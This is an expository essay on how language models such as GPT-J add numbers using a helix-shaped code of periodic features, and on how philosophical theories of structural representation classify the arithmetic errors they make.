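# Misrepresentation and arithmetic errors in helix-based addition by language models

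## How a language model adds with a helix code

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into them, yet even models of modest size complete most two-digit additions correctly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how they do this by trying to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that three such models store each number as a helix-shaped pattern and add by combining two of these patterns into a third.

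The models also make systematic errors. When GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, gets a sum wrong, its answer tends to be off by exactly ten. The helix-shaped pattern for the answer may represent the wrong number, or it may represent the right number and later parts of the model misread it. It is also possible that the pattern never represented an exact number, in which case it could not have misrepresented one. Choosing between these explanations takes some philosophy, but it first requires understanding how the model adds.

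### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in the cases discussed here, whole numbers such as 46. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting point of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, has 28 layers, and each of its residual streams is 4,096 numbers wide.

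Every layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Addition needs them because the two operands are on different tokens and the model must produce the answer at the last token, the equals sign. The MLP works within a single stream. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function and writes a result back to the stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the heads as routers and the MLPs as the place where the model combines and enriches what the heads deliver. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next piece of text.

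Researchers often find out what a stream contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, from the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

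Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state by changing that state. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save an internal state, then run it on a second prompt, overwrite the corresponding state with the saved one, and observe the output. In Millière and Buckner's example, the saved state comes from a prompt about the capital of France and goes into a prompt about the capital of Germany. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved state carried information that the model uses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the transplant matters. Copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. A component can pass one test and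 fail the other. Path patching is a finer version in which the transplanted state can influence only one chosen downstream component.

### Vehicles, contents, producers and consumers

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blow down the street and mistakes it for a cat. The vehicle is presumably some state of that person's nervous system, and its content has to do with a cat, even though no cat is there.

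In a language model, the obvious candidates for vehicles are patterns of activation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) follows the common practice of treating the activity of a layer with n units as a point in n-dimensional space, so that one can ask which points are close together. Such a point is correct or incorrect because of its content. For example, the state at the last token of "46+37=" is correct if its content is 83 and incorrect if its content is 73. What gives a state its content is disputed. The answer that best suits a helix appeals to structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent.

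The terms "producer" and "consumer" come from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains them with the alarm calls of monkeys that run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. On the theory Papineau sets out, the consumer's response determines what the call means. The call that sends monkeys into the trees means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right thing to do when there is a leopard. In a model, the producers of an internal state are the parts that build it, and its consumers are the later parts that read it and act on it.

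### A number as a helix

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that language models add using Fourier features, components of the internal state that rise and fall periodically as the number grows. In their analysis, the MLP layers mainly used low-frequency features to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly used high-frequency features to determine properties such as whether the answer is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that these features together form a helix.

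They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and took the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, brought out a different regularity. Along the leading direction the states for 0 to 99 lie in order and nearly in a straight line, and at 100 there is a sharp break. A line and several circles together suggest this formula:

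helix(n) = C · B(n)

B(n) = [ n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100) ]

Here n is the number, B(n) is a list of nine values computed from n alone, and C is a matrix of coefficients that maps those nine values to the 4,096 dimensions of the stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated C by linear regression, and at a given layer it is the same for every number. The entry n in B(n) is the linear term. Each cosine-sine pair places n on a circle, and n goes around the circle once every T steps, where T is the period. The linear term and a single circle together trace an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Four circles along one shared axis need more than three dimensions, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix.

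The pattern this formula describes is called the helix code. An operand state is the helix code on the token of a number that the model is about to add. The sum state is the corresponding pattern for the result, which the model builds at the last token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 in the formula partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The period of 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but vanished when they analysed 361, which they consider a weakness of the Fourier analysis. They base their case for the period of 2 on the interventions that followed. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that different language models learn similar periodic number codes.

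### 46 + 37 on four circles

On a circle of period T, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360/T degrees. The turn is 180 degrees for period 2, 72 degrees for period 5, 36 degrees for period 10 and 3.6 degrees for period 100. The positions for the sum 46 + 37 are as follows:

| Component | 46 | 37 | 83 | 183 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 46 | 37 | 83 | 183 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
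| Period 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 216° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | 108° |
| Period 100 | 165.6° | 133.2° | 298.8° | 298.8° |

In every row, the entries for 46 and 37 add up to the entry for 83 after dropping full turns. On the circle of period 10, only the last digit matters. The 6 of 46 sits at 216 degrees. Adding 252 degrees, the angle of 7, gives 468 degrees, or 108 degrees after dropping a full turn, which is the angle of 3. This gives the correct units digit, but the circle does not represent the carried ten. The circle of period 100 and the linear term add the full numbers, 46 and 37, and place the sum in the eighties, so no separate carry step is needed.

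This way of adding is called the Clock algorithm, and in a companion blog post Subhash Kantamneni likens it to adding angles on a clock face. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), Nanda and colleagues found it in 2023 in a much smaller transformer that had learned addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap round to zero as hours do at twelve; that model was trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and got all the others right. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the same year. Ordinary sums do not wrap round, so a language model needs something besides small circles to add them.

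Rotation is harder for a network than it looks. If the model merely added the two vectors on the circle of period 10, the result would point to 234 degrees, halfway between 216 and 252, and no whole number lives there. A true rotation takes multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

With x = 216° and y = 252°, the top line gives (−0.81)(−0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95), which is about −0.31, the cosine of 108°. Some part of the model must therefore multiply features of one operand by features of the other, which addition in the residual stream cannot do.

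Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a preliminary test of why a model might use circles instead of a number line. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99, and it fitted very well, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they added numbers by adding positions on the line, they got less than 20 per cent of the sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent. Small errors along the line turn 83 into 82 or 84. The circles protect against such errors because neighbouring numbers, though only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, are at opposite points on the circle of period 2.

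The helix code protects unevenly against errors. The numbers 73, 83 and 93 share the same point on each of the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Each differs from the next only by 36 degrees on the circle of period 100 and by ten units on the linear term.

The circles cannot distinguish 83 from 183. Their periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which all divide 100, so adding 100 makes a whole number of turns around each circle and returns to the same point. All eight circular coordinates are the same for both numbers, and only the linear term in the formula differs. Operands between 0 and 99 don't have this problem, but their sums run up to 198, so 46 + 37 and 99 + 84 land on the same point of every circle. A real model may have other ways to tell such sums apart. Among the late neurons that raise the logits of particular answers in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a surprising number with a period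 of 200, which they suggest might serve to distinguish 0–99 from 100–198.

The ambiguity shows up in practice. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for this intermediate sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose, and 114 was sometimes the more likely answer. They suggest this happens because calendar sums are always small, so the model never has to represent the hundreds when it computes them.

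### Does the model use it?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. The prompts for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B included an instruction to output only a number, because a bare "a+b=" had given clearly worse results.

The researchers' main evidence that the model uses the helix code in these sums is a patching experiment. For example, the clean prompt might be 46+37 and the corrupted prompt 12+37. They saved the state on the token 46 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, they replaced the state on the token 12 with either that saved state or the formula's reconstruction of it, helix(46), which omits whatever the formula fails to capture. They then measured how much each replacement raised the logit of the clean answer, 83. If the reconstruction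 restores the answer nearly as well as the saved state, the formula has kept most of what the model uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark use "logit difference" for the change in one answer's logit from the corrupted run to the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use it for the gap between the logits of two rival answers, such as Paris and Rome, so Kantamneni and Tegmark's figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, and at the best layer for each method, patching in the genuine state raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, and patching in the helix reconstruction raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A reconstruction from the nine leading principal components, which has as many dimensions as the helix but selects them only by how much the data vary, raised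 it by 6.13. A reconstruction from nine powers of n, which is not periodic, raised it by 3.09.

The circles without the linear term reached 6.83, so the linear term added fairly little. This is expected for operands below 100, because each already has its own place on the largest circle.

Several checks support the result. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data. A helix fitted on 80 per cent of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the other 20 per cent. Results for the second operand were similar to those for the first. Deleting the helix dimensions from the residual stream also damaged performance about as much as deleting the entire state.

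The helix code is a less complete description for other tasks. It did better than the principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, but worse when the model divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, multiplied by 1.5, or solved x − a = 0 for x. GPT-J's number states evidently contain information that the formula misses, even if addition mostly uses the part it captures.

To reduce noise, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only prompts that the model completes correctly. Their experiments establish that the helix code helps produce right answers, but they do not show what the operand states or the sum state look like when the model answers incorrectly.

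### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the whole computation only in GPT-J, whose simple MLPs make neurons easier to interpret. They describe four steps.

The model first forms each operand's state on that operand's token. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then moves these states to the last token. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads recovers 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 move the operand states. Five more, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read the finished sum state and pass it towards the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, handle both operand and sum states, and are the only heads that might help perform the addition itself.

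MLPs 14 to 18 do most of the adding and build the sum state at the last token, which MLPs 19 to 27 then use to produce logits. The evidence for this division comes from comparing each MLP's total effect, which includes everything later components do with its output, with its direct effect on the logits, which path patching isolates. Through layers 14 to 18, the formula helix(a+b) fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect, through later components. From layer 19 on, the formula fits the outputs less well and more of the effect on the logits is direct. At some layers the formula, with its nine parameters, accounts for the state at the last token better than 27 principal components do.

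Individual neurons show the same division between earlier and later layers. GPT-J can complete 80 per cent of the prompts with only 4,587 of its neurons, about one per cent, when all the others stay at their average values. These neurons' inputs vary periodically with a, b and a + b, and the most common periods are again 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with fitted waves of those periods, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. The fitted inputs depend mainly on a and b separately in the earlier MLPs, and mainly on the sum from layer 19 onward.

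In philosophers' terms, the sum state is a vehicle with fairly well-defined producers and consumers. The producers are MLPs 14 to 18 and the heads that feed them, and the consumers are MLPs 19 to 27 and a few late heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark find the split at layer 19 both in what the MLPs write and in what their neurons read. They describe each group of MLPs as primarily, not exclusively, doing its job, but the split is clear enough for it to make sense to say that one side did its job and the other did not. Their diagnosis of GPT-J's errors depends on this split, because they attribute the errors to the reading of the sum state.

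### Gaps in the account

The largest gap in the 2025 account is the computation inside MLPs 14 to 18. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that operand states go into these MLPs and a sum state comes out, but they could not isolate the steps in between. They conjecture that the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the ones above. Some small transformers that learn modular addition instead use the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the halfway angle, 234 degrees in the example, and doubles it (468 degrees is 108 after a full turn). GPT-J might use the Clock algorithm as one method among several.

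For Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues have since identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that do most of the adding there. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86. The 28 fall into separate groups for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron shifts the state in its own direction by an amount that depends on the operands, and the shifts add up to a vector that points to the angle of the sum. Llama's MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the stream. In the calendar tasks, many neurons take one operand from each reading, which gives the kind of product a rotation needs. In plain addition, the neurons mix both operands in both readings, so the mechanism is less clear-cut. Feucht and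 colleagues think they are missing some neurons with long periods, because the remaining errors come mostly from sums of two large numbers.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, the helix formula fitted the operand states of Llama3.1-8B well, but it fitted the sum state noticeably worse than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They attribute this to Llama's gated MLPs, which may allow methods that the simpler models lack. Feucht and colleagues also list periods of 20 and 50, which the formula does not include. A detailed finding about errors in one of these models may therefore not hold for another.

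These findings concern whole numbers from 0 to 99 whose sum is a single token. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361 and Llama3.1-8B for numbers up to 999, so every sum in this range qualifies. The code may change for larger numbers, since the break at 100 in GPT-J's states suggests that three-digit numbers occupy a different region of the space. Models such as Gemma-2-9B split every number into digits, so they must also have some way of combining the digits before or after they add.

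## When a structural representation counts as wrong

A state in the helix code seems to represent 83 because of its position among the other states, one step past the state for 82 and ten steps past the state for 73. Philosophers often think about representation this way, usually with maps as their model. This view easily explains why a good map is useful, but it is harder to use it to explain what makes a map inaccurate or a sum wrong.

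### Structural correspondence

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines the central notion. Take some vehicles v1, v2 and so on, with a relation V that can hold between them, and some things in the world, with a relation H that can hold between those. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair i and j,

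V(vi, vj) ↔ H(f(vi), f(vj))

Two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things they map to stand in relation H. On a map, V might be lying within 5 cm of each other on the page, and H lying within 5 km of each other on the ground. In the helix code, the vehicles are the states, the things they map to are the numbers from 0 to 99, and f takes helix(n) to n. V could hold between two states when the second is 3.6 degrees further round the largest circle and one unit further along the linear term. H would then hold between a number and the next one.

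Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. Two vehicles can map to the same thing, so a code may contain duplicates, but one vehicle cannot map to two things. An isomorphism also rules out duplicates.

The difficulty is that correspondences of this kind are everywhere. Shea's example uses the dominance relation in a group of macaques. Any set of the same number of objects can be paired one to one with the macaques, in any way, and V can be defined to hold between two objects whenever dominance holds between their macaques. The objects then satisfy the definition, although nobody has done anything to them. Similarly, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. That correspondence did not provide a usable map, which took the Survey of India years of work to produce.

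Even requiring the mapping to preserve addition does not determine which number a state represents. Suppose f maps each state helix(n) to 3n. The states for 46, 37 and 83 then map to 138, 111 and 249, and 138 + 111 = 249. Every sum that is correct under the ordinary mapping is also correct under f, so helix(83) could represent either 83 or 249 by this criterion.

### Exploitation

Shea's remedy is to count only the correspondences that a system uses. His main example is place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that trace routes through the arena, including routes it is about to take to food. Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that the rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence. If so, the rat's brain uses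 co-activation between cells as a stand-in for distance between places.

A structural correspondence is exploitable, in Shea's sense, if it meets two conditions. First, the system's processing must be systematically sensitive to V, so that V has the same kind of downstream effect whichever vehicles it relates. Second, H and the things it relates must matter to the system, given its task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly across varying conditions and tends to produce because of natural selection, learning, its own persistence or a designer's intention. An exploitable correspondence fixes content when it also explains, without the help of some further correspondence, how the system performs its task functions. Two vehicles related by V then represent that H holds between the corresponding things.

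Williams turns these conditions into two questions that researchers can ask about a language model. The causal sensitivity question is whether later processing responds to the internal relation. For instance, slight differences in colour between neurons might mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain takes a neuron's colour as an input. The success relevance question is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal structure matches a given external one. Distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons might by chance mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to those internal distances, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

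The helix code does fairly well on both causal sensitivity and success relevance. The patching experiments on GPT-J are evidence of causal sensitivity. Success relevance rules out the tripled mapping, which pairs the state for 83 with 249. A model succeeds at "46+37=" by producing 83, and its state's match with 249 could explain that success only through its match with 83.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, distinguishes two readings of what it means to use a structure. On the looser one, a system need only use the individual vehicles, and the correspondence explains why each vehicle occurs at the right time. A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on in response to a bat's ultrasound would then count as a structural representation, which few defenders of the notion want. On the stricter reading, the system must use the relations between vehicles, as a traveller uses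 the distances between dots on a map, so the cricket's cell does not count.

A honeybee that has found nectar dances at an angle to the vertical that matches the nectar's direction relative to the sun. On Shea's stricter view, the dance gets its content from its correlation with that direction, not from the structure of the whole system of dances, because other bees act on one dance at a time and never compare dances. GPT-J's middle layers combine two operand states, which looks more like using a map, but its later layers read one sum state at a time, as bees do with dances. The sum state may therefore get its content partly from correlation. This matters little for the question of error, because on either basis a rule pairs states with numbers, and the system's use of the states selects the rule.

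### The misplaced street

The notion of representation that matters in cognitive science, as Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, notes, allows for misrepresentation. A theory that leaves no room for error has therefore failed to capture it. The simplest structural theory, on which a vehicle represents whatever it matches best, seems to fail in just this way:

1. A vehicle represents whatever its structure best matches.
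2. A vehicle misrepresents something only if it represents that thing and fails to match it.
3. Whenever a vehicle fails to match one arrangement of things, it perfectly matches some other arrangement, actual or merely possible.
4. By 1 and 3, the vehicle represents that other arrangement.
5. By 2 and 4, the vehicle does not misrepresent anything.

A street map might be right in every detail except that it shows Mill Lane one block east of its true position. Visitors who trust it will end up in the wrong street and say the map is wrong. Yet the map perfectly mirrors a possible town that differs from the real one only in having Mill Lane a block further east, so on premise 1 it is a flawless map of that town.

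If only actual towns count, the real town is probably the best match, and the map does misrepresent it. But what the map represents would then depend on what other towns exist. If developers on another continent built a town with Mill Lane one block further east, the map would represent that town perfectly, and the visitors could no longer call it wrong.

Requiring an exact correspondence with the real town doesn't help either, because the formal definition has to hold for every pair of vehicles. If the map puts Mill Lane nearer to the station than to the church, and it is in fact nearer to the church, the definition fails. The relations on the map then have no structural correspondence to those on the ground, so the map does not represent the town, even badly.

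Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, raise a similar objection to Andreas Bartels's homomorphism account of scientific representation. Bartels claimed that homomorphism shows how representation differs from both misrepresentation and non-representation. Pero and Suárez reply that these distinctions depend entirely on a separate "representational mechanism", which does not depend on any structural condition. Bartels had also proposed a weakened homomorphism that would tolerate inaccuracy. They argue that the weakened version is no longer a morphism, and that every type of morphism leaves out at least one familiar kind of inaccurate scientific model. The first objection matters more for the misplaced street. If it is right, improving the mathematics will not fix the simple theory, because something other than the degree of match has to determine what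 the map is a map of.

### Content and target

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) keeps the idea that a representation fits its own content but rejects premise 2. On his view, error is a mismatch between a representation's content and its target, which is whatever the system is using it to represent on that occasion.

His example is a chess program that stores board positions as tables. When it considers a sequence of moves, it needs a table of the resulting position. By mistake it builds a table of a different position, a stalemate, and so it rejects a move that would not have led to stalemate. The table specifies the stalemate position accurately, and the error is using it for the position after the moves. In the same way, the street map is wrong because its content, the imaginary town, differs from its target, the real town.

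Cummins calls a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing an "intender", and he holds that intenders determine targets. For example, if a program has a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, the rest of the program uses any table stored there as the current position, so the current position is the target. The same representation can therefore be correct when one intender produces it and an error when another does. Suppose a bell makes Pavlov's dog produce an internal representation of food. There is no error if the mechanism that produces it has the function of representing what the dog should expect next, but there is an error if its function is to represent the sound the dog is hearing.

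A representation can be an error without being false. Cummins imagines a student who has to choose the best description of the word-superiority effect. The student picks the statement that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. The statement is true, but the right answer also covers pronounceable non-words, so the student has made an error. A state in the helix code specifies a number without asserting anything, so it is neither true nor false, but it can still be an error. The state for 73 is correct at the end of "50+23=" and an error at the end of "46+37=", where the target is 83.

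This reply answers the argument about the misplaced street, but it doesn't settle what fixes the target or what narrows down the content. Cummins appeals to function to fix the target, but function itself needs explaining. If structure alone determined the content of helix(83), its contents would include 249 as well as 83, and a defender of the view would need a reason to compare the target with one and not the other.

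### Errors that the code makes unavoidable

In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins divides errors by whether the system could have avoided them with the representations available to it. An error is forced when the system's scheme contains no representation of the target. For example, a map-maker with only three colours cannot always give neighbouring territories different colours. An error is unforced when the scheme contains the right representation but the system uses another. For example, a zoologist who knows what voles are may still mistake one for a mouse.

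Cummins also distinguishes what a scheme can represent from a system's ability to use it. English grammar is adequate for nesting clauses to any depth, but listeners lose track at a depth of about three, apparently because they lack the short-term memory.

These distinctions also apply to the helix code. If a model had only the four circles, confusing 83 with 183 would be a forced error. A model that also has the linear term and still confuses them is either making an unforced error or failing to exploit the information it has. Confusing 83 with 73 is not forced even on the circles alone, because the two numbers lie at different points on the largest one. A model's later layers might still be too coarse to use that difference reliably.

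### Millikan: a mapping and a function

Isomorphism is prominent in Ruth Millikan's theory, which uses biological function to account for error. One looks at past occasions when consumers' responses to a representation led to survival and reproduction, and asks what explains the success. For bee dances, the explanation cites a mapping rule: when a bee danced at a certain angle to the vertical, there was nectar at the same angle from the sun. That rule gives the content of every dance, including those that send bees to the wrong place. A bee that dances at 84 degrees when the nectar is at 60 has misrepresented the direction, even if no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees before.

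On this view premise 1 is false, since a vehicle need not represent what it best matches. The relevant rule for a street map is the one that explains how such maps have got people to their destinations. By that rule, the line for Mill Lane stands for the real Mill Lane but puts it in the wrong place.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, accepts much of this but argues that the isomorphism does not help determine content. He imagines two codes for distance. In the orderly one, more waggles in the dance mean closer nectar, so that two waggles stand for 150 metres, three for 100 and four for 75. In the shuffled one, two waggles stand for 300 metres, three for 60 and four for 150. If follower bees had flown the distances in the shuffled code, and dancing bees had kept to it often enough, the dances would have had the contents that code assigns. Both codes are isomorphisms, and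 on Millikan's theory the choice between them depends on how the follower bees respond and on the regularities that made those responses successful.

This helps Millikan answer the objection that isomorphisms are too easy to find, because her account does not need them to be rare. It also means that her explanation of error does not depend on structure, which is close to what Pero and Suárez say about scientific models. An orderly code still has one advantage over a shuffled one, which is only a list, because it extends to cases that have never come up. It would make sense to say that a model's state for the sum 83 was out of place among the others if later layers read the states by a general rule, but not if they treated each state as an entry in a list.

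### Shea: the correspondence that explains success

Structure has a larger role in Shea's own theory than in Millikan's. Shea also rejects premise 1, but on grounds that apply directly to maps. On his theory, content is fixed by the correspondence that explains how the system came to perform its task functions and how it performs them robustly, and that need not be the closest match. Suppose that co-activation between a rat's place cells tracked differences in light intensity more exactly than it tracked distance. Shea holds that the cells would still represent distance, because distance directly explains how the rat reaches food, whereas light could explain it only through its correlation with distance.

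Shea offers a rough test that compares candidate correspondences by how much a closer match would raise the system's chances of performing its task, and how much a looser match would lower them. The candidate with the largest effect is probably the right one. The street map already matches the imaginary town exactly. Moving Mill Lane back to its true position would spoil that match but improve the match with the real town, and more visitors would arrive. The test therefore favours the real town, although the map fits it less well. Shea warns that the test can be empty or indeterminate.

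This only works if a correspondence can hold approximately, and Shea allows that it can. A map with one street out of place still explains most successful journeys. But if approximate correspondences count, several slightly different ones may explain a system's success equally well, leaving the content indeterminate between them. The standard for judging a state wrong can therefore be no more exact than the system's past success supports.

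Rupert (2021), in a symposium paper on the book, objects that Shea gives success and failure too large a role in the subject. Rupert argues that cognitive science tries to explain why people's behaviour departs from chance, whether or not the behaviour succeeds at anything. For example, someone who has glimpsed the word "stamp" may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked for pieces of furniture, and it is hard to say whether that is a success or a failure.

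This objection has less force for sums, which have right answers. Rupert's point that processes are often noisy and imprecise, even where it is tempting to assign them a precise function, is more relevant here. Rupert compares assigning such a function to claiming to have Roger Federer's competence at tennis but just never playing up to it. One could similarly doubt that a model computes addition if it gets a fifth of its sums wrong. Calling any of the model's states wrong also presupposes an answer to a further question, namely what task function its training fixed.

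### Three ways for 83 to become 73

Suppose for now that the task is addition and that a model completes "46+37=" with 73. At least three faults could have caused this answer.

The model may build the wrong state even when the code is sound. Suppose the correct answer is 83, but the middle layers put the state for 73 at the last token. The later layers correctly read it as 73, and the model prints 73. This production failure is a clear case of misrepresentation, because the state's content is 73 and its target is 83. It is also an unforced error in Cummins's sense, because the code has a state for 83. The model may still build the right state for other sums that make 83, such as "50+33=".

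Alternatively, the code may be broken at one point. Every number's state might lie where the formula puts it except the state for 83, which lies much too close to the state for 73. The model would then build the same displaced state for 46+37, 50+33 and 41+42, and its later layers would tend to produce 73 each time. This is a mapping failure, like the misplaced street. The simple matching theory finds no error here, but Shea's theory does, because the general rule that explains the model's success with the other numbers still assigns this state's position to a number near 73. The verdict also depends on the later layers. If they had been trained to output 83 from the displaced state, the model would answer correctly and its code would merely be irregular, like the shuffled waggles. If the states for 73 and 83 coincided exactly, the code would have no separate vehicle for 83, and some errors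 would be unavoidable.

The remaining case is a reading failure, in which the middle layers build the state for 83 in the correct position but the later layers raise the logit of 73 above that of 83. The sum state's content matches its target, so it does not misrepresent anything. The fault is a miscomputation, a step that departs from the function the model is supposed to compute. On theories where the response of a state's consumers, here the later layers, determines its content, those layers can misread the state only if they read it correctly in other cases. If they always responded to this state with 73, it would represent 73, and the fault would lie in the layers that build it.

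| | State at the end of "46+37=" | Other sums that make 83 | Does the state misrepresent the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production failure | The state for 73 | May come out right | Yes |
| Mapping failure | The model's usual state for 83, which is out of place | Show the same fault | Yes on Shea's theory, no on the simple matching theory |
| Reading failure | The state for 83, in its proper place | Depends on what went wrong in the later layers | No |

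Activation patching can show whether an error comes from the sum state or from later layers. If the correct sum is 83 but the model prints 73, an experimenter can replace the sum state with the formula's state for 83. If the model then prints 83, the original state was at fault. If it still prints 73, the later layers are at fault. Distinguishing a production failure from a mapping failure requires testing many prompts with the same sum to see whether the state is out of place every time.

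Real states are unlikely to fall exactly on the formula's points. Accuracy comes in degrees, as Cummins stresses, and the size of an error is different from its seriousness. Suppose the small circles correctly give a last digit of 3, and the sum state lies at 285 degrees on the circle of period 100. That is closer to the point for 83, at 298.8 degrees, than to the point for 73, at 262.8. If the model prints 73, it is unclear whether the middle layers placed the state badly or the later layers read it badly. The answer depends on how far the state usually strays when the model gets its sums right. If deviations of 14 degrees are common in correct answers, the later layers normally read such states correctly and failed to do so here. If correct answers nearly always come from states within a few degrees of the right place, the middle layers placed this state badly.

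## Which mistakes models make when they add

If a model completes "46+37=" with 73, the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the middle layers built the wrong state or the later layers misread the right one. Wrong answers are far from random, however. Researchers have collected them from many models, and most fall into a few kinds, which the sum 147 + 255 = 402 can illustrate:

| Kind of error | Example of a wrong answer | What went wrong |
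|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 401 | The size is nearly right but the last digit is wrong |
| Carry | 392 | The model dropped the ten from 7 + 5 = 12 |
| Magnitude | 422 or 602 | The last digit is right but the answer is off by 20 or 200 |
| Misalignment | 2697 | The 255 slipped one column to the left, as if the sum were 147 + 2550 |

These kinds of error overlap because some describe an error's size and others its cause. If the correct sum is 402, the answer 392 is off by ten, so a researcher who records only sizes will count it as a magnitude error. It also counts as a carry error because a carry was due. When a model adds two numbers, the carry into any column is 0 or 1, so one missed or invented carry can make the answer wrong by 10 or 100 but not by 20 or 200. "Off by one" can mean that the whole answer is one too high or too low, like 401, or that a single digit is, like the first digit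 of 302.

### Errors in multiples of ten

The first counts concern models that are now old. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of up to 260. The error was a multiple of ten in 93 per cent of GPT-J's mistakes and 73 per cent of Phi-2's, compared with about 10 per cent if wrong answers had been spread evenly. Among closed models, the figures were 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87 per cent for PaLM-2. The closed models did well on the task, so their percentages may be based on few mistakes.

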